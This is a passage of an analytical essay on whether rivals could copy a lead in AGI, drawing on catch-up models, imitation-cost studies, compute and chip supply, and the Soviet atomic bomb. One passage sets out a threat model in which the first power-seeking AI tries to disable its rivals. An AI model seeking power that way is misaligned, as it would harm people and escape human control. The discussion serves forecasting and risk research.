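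Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The effect is modest partly because Gan starts both cases from the same six-month lag, before slower copying has had time to widen the gap. The follower's own research matters more. A follower that copied nothing but had as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Good security would therefore do little to preserve a lead over a rival with equal compute.

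### From a capability gap to power

Even a wide gap in capability would not necessarily give the leader power over its rivals. Grace pointed out that copies of an AI could together be more productive than all of humanity without anyone being able to take over the world. If the developer had sold versions to many customers, the copies would work for different people with different aims.

The atomic bomb complicates this case, because the United States was the only country that had it for about four years and still did not dominate the world. One member of Grace's reading group thought the United States could have done so by attacking Soviet cities in the first year while quickly building more bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

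In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein proposed a simple test of when a lead is enough. They assume that the first power-seeking AI will try to disable its rivals as soon as it can. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where attack time and defence time are how long each side needs to prepare after its own takeoff. In one of their examples, the attack takes about 30 units of time, the lag is 15 and the defence takes 3. The rival is ready after 18 units, long before the attack, and with modest uncertainty about each figure the first AI has only a 0.3 percent chance of prevailing. In another, the lag is 60 and the attack takes 6, so the first AI almost certainly wins.

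The length of the takeoff, which Bostrom emphasises, cancels out of this inequality because both AIs have to go through one. It can still matter indirectly, since an AI that had improved explosively would presumably need less time to prepare an attack. Nobody knows what the attack and defence times would be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. With more investment, a defender may find and fix nearly all its weaknesses.

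Gan also has to assume that a temporary lead is worth having. In one run of the model, both sides agree to a 36-month pause, but the follower secretly keeps working and overtakes the leader. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if it could use its better AI before then.

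## The case that only a few well-equipped rivals can copy

A rival that knows exactly how the first project built AGI still needs chips, data and skilled staff to build its own. If few rivals have them, the leader will lose its monopoly, but only to a handful of companies and states. The reasoning behind this middle view predates modern AI and comes from studies of how companies learn from competitors and how states copy one another's weapons.

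### Why copying takes research

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. Prior knowledge also helps individuals learn. In one study they cite, students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

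A company often picks up this background knowledge as a by-product of its own research, so research both produces discoveries and helps the company use other people's. Cohen and Levinthal thought companies pay for basic research that competitors can read partly because it prepares them to respond quickly when somebody else makes a major advance.

Hiring experts doesn't solve the problem immediately, because they have to learn the company's own needs and procedures before they can be of much use. In a fast-moving field, a company that stops doing research may not notice that a new technology matters, and by the time it does, it has more to learn. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout".

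Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea that research helps companies learn, using figures from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers. If the idea is right, companies should do more research where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to apply. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder to apply than applied science, since nobody produces it with a particular company in mind. As they predicted, research spending rose more with the relevance of basic science to an industry than with the relevance of applied science. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, perhaps because it was advancing so fast that companies had to do research just to follow it. These results suggest that companies expect research to help them learn, but the evidence is indirect, because the study did not measure whether the bigger spenders copied faster.

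If Cohen and Levinthal are right, the two parts of Gan's follower equation are connected, because a follower that does less research also copies more slowly. In the earlier example, the follower's own research added 0.6 units a month and it settled four months behind. If its own research falls to 0.3, it settles seven months behind. If its copying rate also halves, it settles fourteen months behind.

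### From battleships to stealth fighters

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that a rising state can copy its rivals' weapons and catch up cheaply. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this was true before the First World War but stopped being true as weapons became more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them may interfere with others.

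Complexity makes copying harder in several ways. An imitator has to master more fields, and to a higher standard. Self-taught mechanics could design and build an aircraft engine in the 1900s, but only a handful of manufacturers can build a modern one. Civilian industry also helps less than it did. Skills learned from making bicycles and sewing machines were useful for making cars, and in the First World War car manufacturers easily went into aircraft and tanks. During the Cold War, a spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how to make the Americans' quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Much of the knowledge is also tacit and spread across thousands of people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so one defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew.

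Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany caught up within three to five years, even though it had only slightly more than a decade of experience building warships and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British shells.

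China had much more help when it tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth aircraft, and it obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on developing engines for combat aircraft. It began work on its own fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017 with older, underpowered engines. The F-22 had also taken about twenty years to develop, so copying saved China little or no time, and Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still inferior. Each J-20 cost an estimated $100–120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22, though a copier would expect to save more on development than on building each aircraft.

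Starting again can be expensive even for the original builder. In 2017, six years after the United States stopped making the F-22, an Air Force study estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

Two cases can't establish a general law, and the evidence about the J-20 ends in early 2019 and comes partly from anonymous sources. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, a 2019 column in The Diplomat, accepts that the argument holds for the most advanced weapons, but objects that governments have export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough. This objection matters for AI because the leading country's hardware advantage depends partly on what it lets its companies sell.

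### Whether software is different

Stolen model weights are ready to run, whereas a spy who steals the plans for a fighter jet still has to build it. Developers can also share code and methods at almost no cost. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) suggested that military uses of AI might spread quickly because private companies were driving its development, limiting the advantage of moving first. It also said that commercial AI might be harder to adapt for military use than many people expected.

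Gilli and Gilli did not think software was easy to copy, and regarded it as one of the hardest parts of a modern aircraft to get right. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 had 5.6 million by 2015. But a fighter's software has to work with one particular set of engines, sensors and control surfaces, whereas most leading AI models share a basic design, and developers train them on chips they can also use for other models.

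In this respect, training a model is closer to building a battleship in 1910 than to building a stealth fighter. The equipment is general-purpose, many of the principles are public, and the main obstacle is the enormous expense. Expense also limited the spread of battleships, since only an industrialised country with a great deal of capital could build a fleet of them. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies fully to the chips, which are among the most complex things that people manufacture, even if it applies only weakly to the models.

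### Three ways to manage with less compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. The difference is real: in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer in their position can invent more efficient methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models to improve its own. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one:

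remaining gap = ratio of compute × (leader's efficiency / follower's efficiency)

If both sides adopt an algorithm that doubles their efficiency, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. The gap falls to 2.5-fold if the follower becomes four times as efficient while the leader's efficiency stays the same.

Epoch AI expects richer developers to invent at least as fast as poorer ones, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A shortage of compute does give researchers a reason to look for savings, and trying a risky method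 takes less compute in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek has made several compute-saving inventions.

**Replicating the leaders' methods.** Rich developers also copy poor ones, by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their staff. A follower that copies a method still needs a new training run. Even if it understood the method on the day the leader released its model, the run might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Copying has not removed the need for experiments either. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments presumably test the companies' own ideas. But if Cohen and Levinthal are right, others are needed for copying, because a follower has to experiment to find out how somebody else's method works.

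RoseTTAFold, the academic copy of AlphaFold 2, shows that a follower with fewer resources can achieve a lot but may still fall short of the original. Its team trained it with roughly half the compute, and it scored about 80 percent on one measure of accuracy, against 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

**Using the leaders' models.** Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising of the three, and estimates with low confidence that it could let a follower get several times more out of its compute. It helps followers much more than leaders, who have no stronger model to learn from. But leaders can keep their best models to themselves, and a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

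Epoch AI concluded that all this probably can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it did not rule out a breakthrough that would. The evidence is sparse, especially about distillation. The conclusion also applies to competition at the frontier. A follower content with last year's capabilities needs much less compute.

### Who has the compute

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share, including machines that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, at about an eighth, or the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips in operations per second.

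Ownership is concentrated within the United States too. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. They rent much of it to other companies, so an AI developer that can pay doesn't need its own data centres. Chinese developers are at a disadvantage here as well, because the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

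American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and of the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. Without the best machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei can't even satisfy demand at home and has shelved its plans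 to sell AI chips abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips together, but its data centres are still comparatively small. The one at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the world's largest site had in August 2024. It may reach 141,000 by early 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months.

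Horinger understates what Chinese developers can use, because many of them train on American chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

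Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing a report in the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date, because Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) reports that the American government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to stop smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation all at once.

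A change in American policy could also increase the number of well-equipped rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### How much a shortage of compute matters

DeepSeek's R1 is a good reason to doubt that compute matters so much. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, although by Epoch AI's estimates it took only about a tenth as much compute to train. The compute comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and used relatively little compute for post-training.

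Even if the tenfold difference is right, R1 may have been an unusually favourable case for a follower. Training models to reason was a new idea that gave much larger savings than most innovations do, and several developers were still working out how to do it. DeepSeek was also approaching the performance of an existing model, which is easier than overtaking the leader. Unlike most small companies, it had been inventing its own training methods and had the staff to understand OpenAI's achievement. R1 is therefore evidence that a skilled follower can manage with less hardware, but not that an unskilled one could.

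A shortage of compute may also delay a follower without stopping it. If the leaders' compute doubles every seven months, as the capacity of the largest data centre has, a rival with a tenth as much compute has what they had 23 months ago. If distillation makes the rival four times as efficient, the remaining 2.5-fold gap amounts to a delay of about nine months. But to stay only nine months behind, the rival has to expand as fast as the leaders do. A rival that cannot afford this will fall further behind each year, and may eventually give up the research it needs to copy at all.

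The middle view would be hard to defend if a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute took the lead on a broad range of private tests. Private tests matter because a developer can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and the range must be broad because distillation can transfer a narrow skill much more easily than general ability. The developer would also need to have as little compute as it appeared to, counting any smuggled or rented chips. Official figures may not show whether it did. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript that puts DeepSeek's stock of Huawei chips at roughly 16,000, said to be equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Any other kinds of chips would have to be added to that total.

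A different kind of counterexample would be a small team with little research experience that reproduced a frontier model from published descriptions, using rented machines. Absorptive capacity would then matter less than Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests. The restrictions of November 2026 may provide a more practical test. If they hold and Chinese developers still keep pace for several years using mainly Chinese chips and their own research, the entry requirements are lower than this view supposes.

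## What imitation costs in ordinary industry

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the cost of imitating new products. For *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981), they asked companies how much money and time it took to develop 48 new products, and how much it took to copy them.

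### Forty-eight new products

The products came from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. The researchers chose the companies and products more or less at random. As Mansfield explained in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they counted everything an imitator spent before its product went on sale. This included applied research, specifications, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, the start-up of manufacturing and marketing, and any work needed to get around the innovator's patents. They measured time from the start of the imitator's research to its product's launch, and considered only legal imitation.

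On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much. For about one in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing. In many of these cases, the innovator had long experience with similar products and had learned things that no patent disclosed and rivals could not easily find out.

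The innovator's lead also depends on when the imitator starts, so the 70 percent figure alone doesn't give its length. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield used data from 100 American companies and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

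Suppose a company spends two years on research, decides to develop a product, and launches it three years later. A rival learns of the decision 15 months after it is made and starts copying at once. It takes 70 percent of the innovator's five years, or three and a half years, and launches 21 months after the original. A second rival copies just as fast but starts only when it fully understands the finished product, a year after the launch, so its copy comes out four and a half years after the original. The first rival might need more than three and a half years, since it has less to copy, but it could take much longer and still launch before the second.

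Learning about a technology is also quicker than building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long companies took to cite one another's work. The most common lag averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

### What research managers estimated

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) covered many more industries but relied on opinion. The researchers asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business what usually happened when a firm in their industry tried to duplicate a competitor's innovation. *Innovation versus Imitation* (Harabi) reported a similar 1988 survey of 358 Swiss companies. The table gives the median estimates. The American estimates are ranges for new products, while the Swiss ones cover both products and manufacturing processes.

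| Innovation | Cost of duplicating it, US (share of innovator's R&D cost) | Cost, Switzerland (share of innovation cost) | Time, US | Time, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 80% | 1–3 years | 2 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 50% | 1–3 years | 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 70% | 1–3 years | 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 40% | 6–12 months | 10 months |

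Managers in both countries thought that copying was usually cheaper than inventing, and that major innovations were harder to copy than typical ones. In the American survey, the median estimate was that only three to five companies could duplicate a major innovation and six to ten a typical one. The Swiss figures were three for a major innovation and five or six for a typical one. These estimates give some support to the view that a successful AGI project would have only a handful of imitators. However, Levin and colleagues surveyed only companies with publicly traded securities, so they probably heard too little about start-ups.

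The American managers also rated ways of protecting an innovation, from 1 (useless) to 7 (very effective). For new products, they gave sales and service 5.6, lead time 5.4, moving quickly down the learning curve (getting better at making something by making a lot of it) 5.1, patents 4.3, and secrecy 3.6. For new manufacturing processes, lead time and learning scored highest, and secrecy, which is easier to keep inside a factory than for a product on sale, scored higher than patents.

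Copying tended to cost more and take longer in industries where managers thought patents were effective. Ratings of the other kinds of protection had little relation to the cost or speed of copying. Managers in industries where copying was cheap were about as likely as others to say that a head start protected them. A company can earn a lot from a product before copies arrive, and may have a better one by then. Mansfield found that innovators often launched products they knew others could copy, because they expected to make a profit anyway.

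When asked how they learned about a competitor's new product, managers rated their own research highest, at 5.0, followed by reverse engineering at 4.8 and licensing at 4.6. Hiring the competitor's researchers scored 4.1. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a company needs to do research to copy.

The survey is better evidence for these broad patterns than for differences between industries. In a comment published with Levin and colleagues' paper, the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that one manager's 5 might be another's 4 or 6. Managers in the same industry disagreed so much about the cost of copying that their answers do not reliably show differences in cost between industries, though their answers about how long copying takes do show differences in time.

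### Why some products are harder to copy

Patents usually hindered imitation less than people often assume. In the 1981 sample, they raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, and imitators copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the increase was below 20 percent for 23 of 33 products, but that patents at least doubled the imitator's costs for six.

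Patents raised the cost of imitation most for drugs, by a median of about 30 percent, compared with 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has more trouble deciding whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. Complexity can also protect a product without patents. Managers thought guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were expensive to duplicate even though patents did little to protect them. A patent can also help imitators, because it discloses how the invention works. For two of the unpatented products in the 1981 sample, secrecy hindered imitators so much that a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker.

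The share of the innovator's money that went on research also helped to explain the differences between products. The earlier calculation of search costs suggests why, since a copier can avoid repeating other people's unsuccessful research but still has to build the product. Mansfield (1988) found in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that American companies spent 18 percent of the cost of a typical new product on applied research. The rest went on specifications (8 percent), a prototype or pilot plant (17 percent), tools, equipment and factories (23 percent), starting up manufacturing (17 percent) and marketing (17 percent).

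If a copier got the applied research for free and paid full price for everything else, it would spend 82 percent as much as the innovator. To reach the 65 percent average, it would also have to cut its other costs by about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that the average imitator saved money on the later stages too, perhaps by copying a design that already worked or avoiding the innovator's production mistakes.

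How much a company saved also depended on its own skill. Mansfield compared 30 American companies with 30 Japanese ones of similar size in the same industries. Each company reported how much time and money it needed for new products based on its own technology and for those based on outside technology. Japanese companies needed about 25 percent less time and 50 percent less money when they used outside technology, while American companies saved hardly anything.

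American companies saved time and money developing a product based on outside technology, but not bringing it to market. They tended to spend heavily on marketing, while Japanese companies redesigned the product and made it cheaper to manufacture. These findings don't contradict the 65 percent average for the 1981 sample, because not all of these products were imitations and the comparison is between two kinds of project at the same company. They show that companies with access to outside technology can differ greatly in what they gain from it.

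Copying also seems to help a company less as it catches up. In *Laggards imitate, leaders innovate*, Liao finds that imitation raises laggards' productivity more than leaders'. The evidence suggests that companies near the frontier have fewer others worth imitating, so they have to search harder for something to copy. Gan's model also assumes that a follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows.

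### From ordinary products to AGI

If AGI were an ordinary product, the estimates for major unpatented innovations would probably be the closest match, because computer manufacturers rated product patents only 3.4 out of 7, one of the lowest scores among the industries with the most respondents. By those estimates, a rival would spend between half and three-quarters as much as the first project and need one to three years. But there are reasons to expect copying AGI to be either harder or easier than this.

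Studies of imitation tend to miss the hardest cases. Of the 48 products in the 1981 study, 34 already had imitators. Those imitators would not include companies that had decided a product was too expensive to copy, or had tried and given up. Mansfield found that products that were cheaper to imitate were more likely to be imitated within four years, so actual imitations are not a fair sample of what companies might want to copy. For the other 14 products, the researchers used the innovators' own estimates. These covered some products that nobody had copied, but an innovator may not know how much its rivals already understand. The economist Richard Gilbert raised a similar problem with the American survey, which left out companies that had failed as competitors. A follower picked at random would probably find copying harder than the averages suggest. Mansfield says in *Microeconomic Policy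 and Technological Change* that nylon, for example, would have been extremely difficult to imitate legally.

The studies also count only what innovators spent on products that reached the market, not what other companies spent on ideas that never worked. This makes copying look more expensive relative to inventing. In the earlier example with 20 approaches, a copier who knew the method spent 51 percent as much as a pioneer who succeeded, or 13 percent once the failed pioneers' spending was included. The 13 percent figure is more relevant to a government deciding whether to fund AGI research or wait and copy it, and the 51 percent figure to a rival trying to catch up with a project that has already succeeded.

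Most of the products in these studies were physical goods, which a rival could buy and take apart. A rival cannot take apart an AI model that customers reach only through an interface. The model is more like a manufacturing process inside a factory, and the American managers rated reverse engineering less effective for processes (4.1) than for products (4.8). AGI is therefore harder to copy than the averages imply, unless a rival can learn enough from the model's answers.

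A rival that stole the weights might copy AGI much more cheaply. Mansfield excluded illegal copying, so the 65 percent average doesn't show what that would cost. Developers can also reuse a data centre for one model after another, so a follower that already has enough chips can avoid much of the expense that an imitator of a new chemical would face. Followers that lack the chips may be unable to afford to copy at all.

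Meta replicated GPT-3 for about 12 percent of the original's computing cost, but most of that saving may have come from waiting for better chips. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. If costs fell in proportion to efficiency, the same work on OpenAI's chips could have cost nearly three-quarters as much as the original. The replica is therefore weak evidence that AI is far cheaper to copy than ordinary products. It is also a single case, with very uncertain figures that leave out salaries.

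The cost of copying might also deter fewer rivals in AGI than it does in ordinary industry. A company won't copy a new kind of plastic if copying it would cost more than the likely profit. A state that thought its security depended on AGI might be willing to spend more than the first project did. Spending more could make copying faster, too. Levin and colleagues mention evidence that companies in some industries can save time this way.

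AGI differs from these products most in that it could help its developer make the next AI. None of these products made its inventor much better at inventing. Manufacturers got better at making the same product as they gained experience, and managers rated even this as one of their best protections against imitation.

Suppose a leader takes 12 months to develop each model, and a rival starts copying each one the day it comes out. If copying takes 70 percent as long, the rival finishes in 8.4 months, well before the next model appears. Now suppose the first model helps the leader finish the second in six months, and the second helps it finish the third in three. If the rival still needs 8.4 months to copy the first model, it will finish more than two months after the second comes out and less than three weeks before the third. The leader will then be further ahead than it was when the first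 model came out, even though copying that model still took only 70 percent as long as inventing it. To keep up, the rival would have to copy faster too, perhaps with help from its own AI or the leader's.

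## How other states copied the atomic bomb

The Soviet Union spared no expense on its first atomic bomb and stole a detailed description of the American one, but still took slightly longer to build it than the United States had. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no state since has built its first bomb faster than the United States did. By contrast, companies that copied ordinary products took, on average, about 70 percent as long as the innovator.

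Atomic bombs get their energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split others. The fuel can be uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is extremely laborious to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium is made in nuclear reactors, and chemists can separate it much more easily. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bombs use a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be many times more powerful.

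### When each state got the bomb

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord lists the dates when the first five nuclear powers developed each weapon. A chapter of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi, gives approximate starting dates for those countries' programmes.

| State | Start of programme | First fission test | Years taken | First thermonuclear test |
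|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 |

France tested its bomb 15 years after the United States and China 19 years after, but each spent about ten of those years without a weapons programme. A long lag can therefore reflect a late start rather than the difficulty of copying.

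Bostrom gives a 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb, from the first American test in November 1952 to a Soviet test in November 1955. In August 1953, the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb that used fusion, but most of its energy came from fission. Counting that test would cut the lag to nine months.

The atomic bomb is better evidence of how long copying takes than satellites, intercontinental missiles and human spaceflight, for which Bostrom gives much shorter lags. The Soviet bomb effort was small until the Americans had finished, while both countries were well advanced in the other three fields before either succeeded.

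### What the Soviet Union knew before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists were working on fission before any spy reported to them. In an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018), the historian David Holloway said that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton studied chain reactions from 1939. By 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Soviet physicists had also worked out that it would need fast neutrons, a point the American programme overlooked for two years, until the British raised it.

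However, they had made a serious mistake in concluding that a reactor would work only with enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. A reactor needs a material such as graphite to slow its neutrons, and they had considered only uniform mixtures of this material and uranium.

The German invasion stopped most of this work in June 1941. That autumn, a spy in London sent Moscow a summary of a British report that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. A year later Stalin ordered a small research project, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. In March 1943 spies reported that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Soviet physicists reconsidered their mixtures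 and almost immediately found the right layout, a lattice of uranium lumps.

Germany missed a similar chance. Its physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it, although a Soviet team had published the correct result in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940. Ord found no sign that the countries that needed the result noticed it at the time.

Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked to add only 400 people to Kurchatov's laboratory.

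### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made building an atomic bomb the state's highest priority. Ord argues that one of the most important secrets had been whether such a bomb was feasible. Governments had hesitated because they couldn't tell whether building one would take years or decades, and if they stopped too early they would lose the money they had spent.

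Britain's first atomic test, in 1952, is better evidence than Hiroshima of how much an existence proof helps other states, because Hiroshima also gave Stalin a much stronger motive to build a bomb. The British test did not threaten France, but according to MacKenzie it weakened the French belief that only a superpower could afford such a programme. In 1954 the French government committed itself to building a bomb.

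The American government told its rivals much more on 12 August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project. A copy cost 35 cents, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had commissioned the report to make clear what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. It covered reactors, plutonium and the separation of uranium, but left out implosion.

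Soviet spies had already reported much of this, so the report was useful mainly as confirmation. But the first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. The editors had meant to leave this out and deleted the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and noticed the deletion.

The Americans had pursued both uranium-235 and plutonium because they couldn't be sure either would work. The report also revealed that both had worked. MacKenzie thinks this gave the Soviets the confidence to concentrate on plutonium first, without an equally urgent effort to separate uranium.

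A country that knew it could build a bomb without Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium separation site, might save more than half the cost, because Oak Ridge took about 60 percent of the project's budget. The plutonium plant at Hanford took 20 percent. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, and all other research together took 8 percent, so a country that got the research for free but repeated everything else would save only that much. The research was worth more than its share of the budget suggests, though, because good physicists were scarce at any price. The Soviets did build enrichment plants, but these produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and the first Soviet bomb didn't need it.

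### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the most valuable Soviet spy. In June 1945, a month before the Americans tested the plutonium bomb, he handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). He also reported that plutonium made in reactors gives off neutrons spontaneously, which would make a gun-type bomb fizzle. That discovery had forced Los Alamos to abandon its plutonium gun in 1944, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director, almost resigned. The Soviets had no plutonium to measure, so Fuchs may have saved them from pursuing the same failed design.

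Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, decided to copy the American one because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly. But he later wrote that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". One reason was that Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so they had to establish the results for themselves. They also had to learn how to cast large blocks of explosive evenly and detonate them simultaneously. Khariton first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number.

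Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet programme are fairly consistent. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believed it saved months or even years. Ord reports that one to two years is a common estimate, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions about two. These are all judgements, because nobody can observe how long the programme would have taken without spies.

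The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites for the two-year figure, attributes it mainly to the news about plutonium in March 1943, which the Soviets would otherwise have learned from the Smyth Report. By his account, a hint about which material to make saved them more time than the drawings of the bomb. That is plausible, because they couldn't build a bomb from the drawings until they had plutonium.

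### Why uranium set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this brought their first reactor forward by a year. That one stockpile may have saved about as much time as all the spying did, by the lower estimates. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, so Groves's monopoly only delayed the Soviets.

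By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Soviets were by then building an arsenal and the Americans had bought uranium that others had mined.

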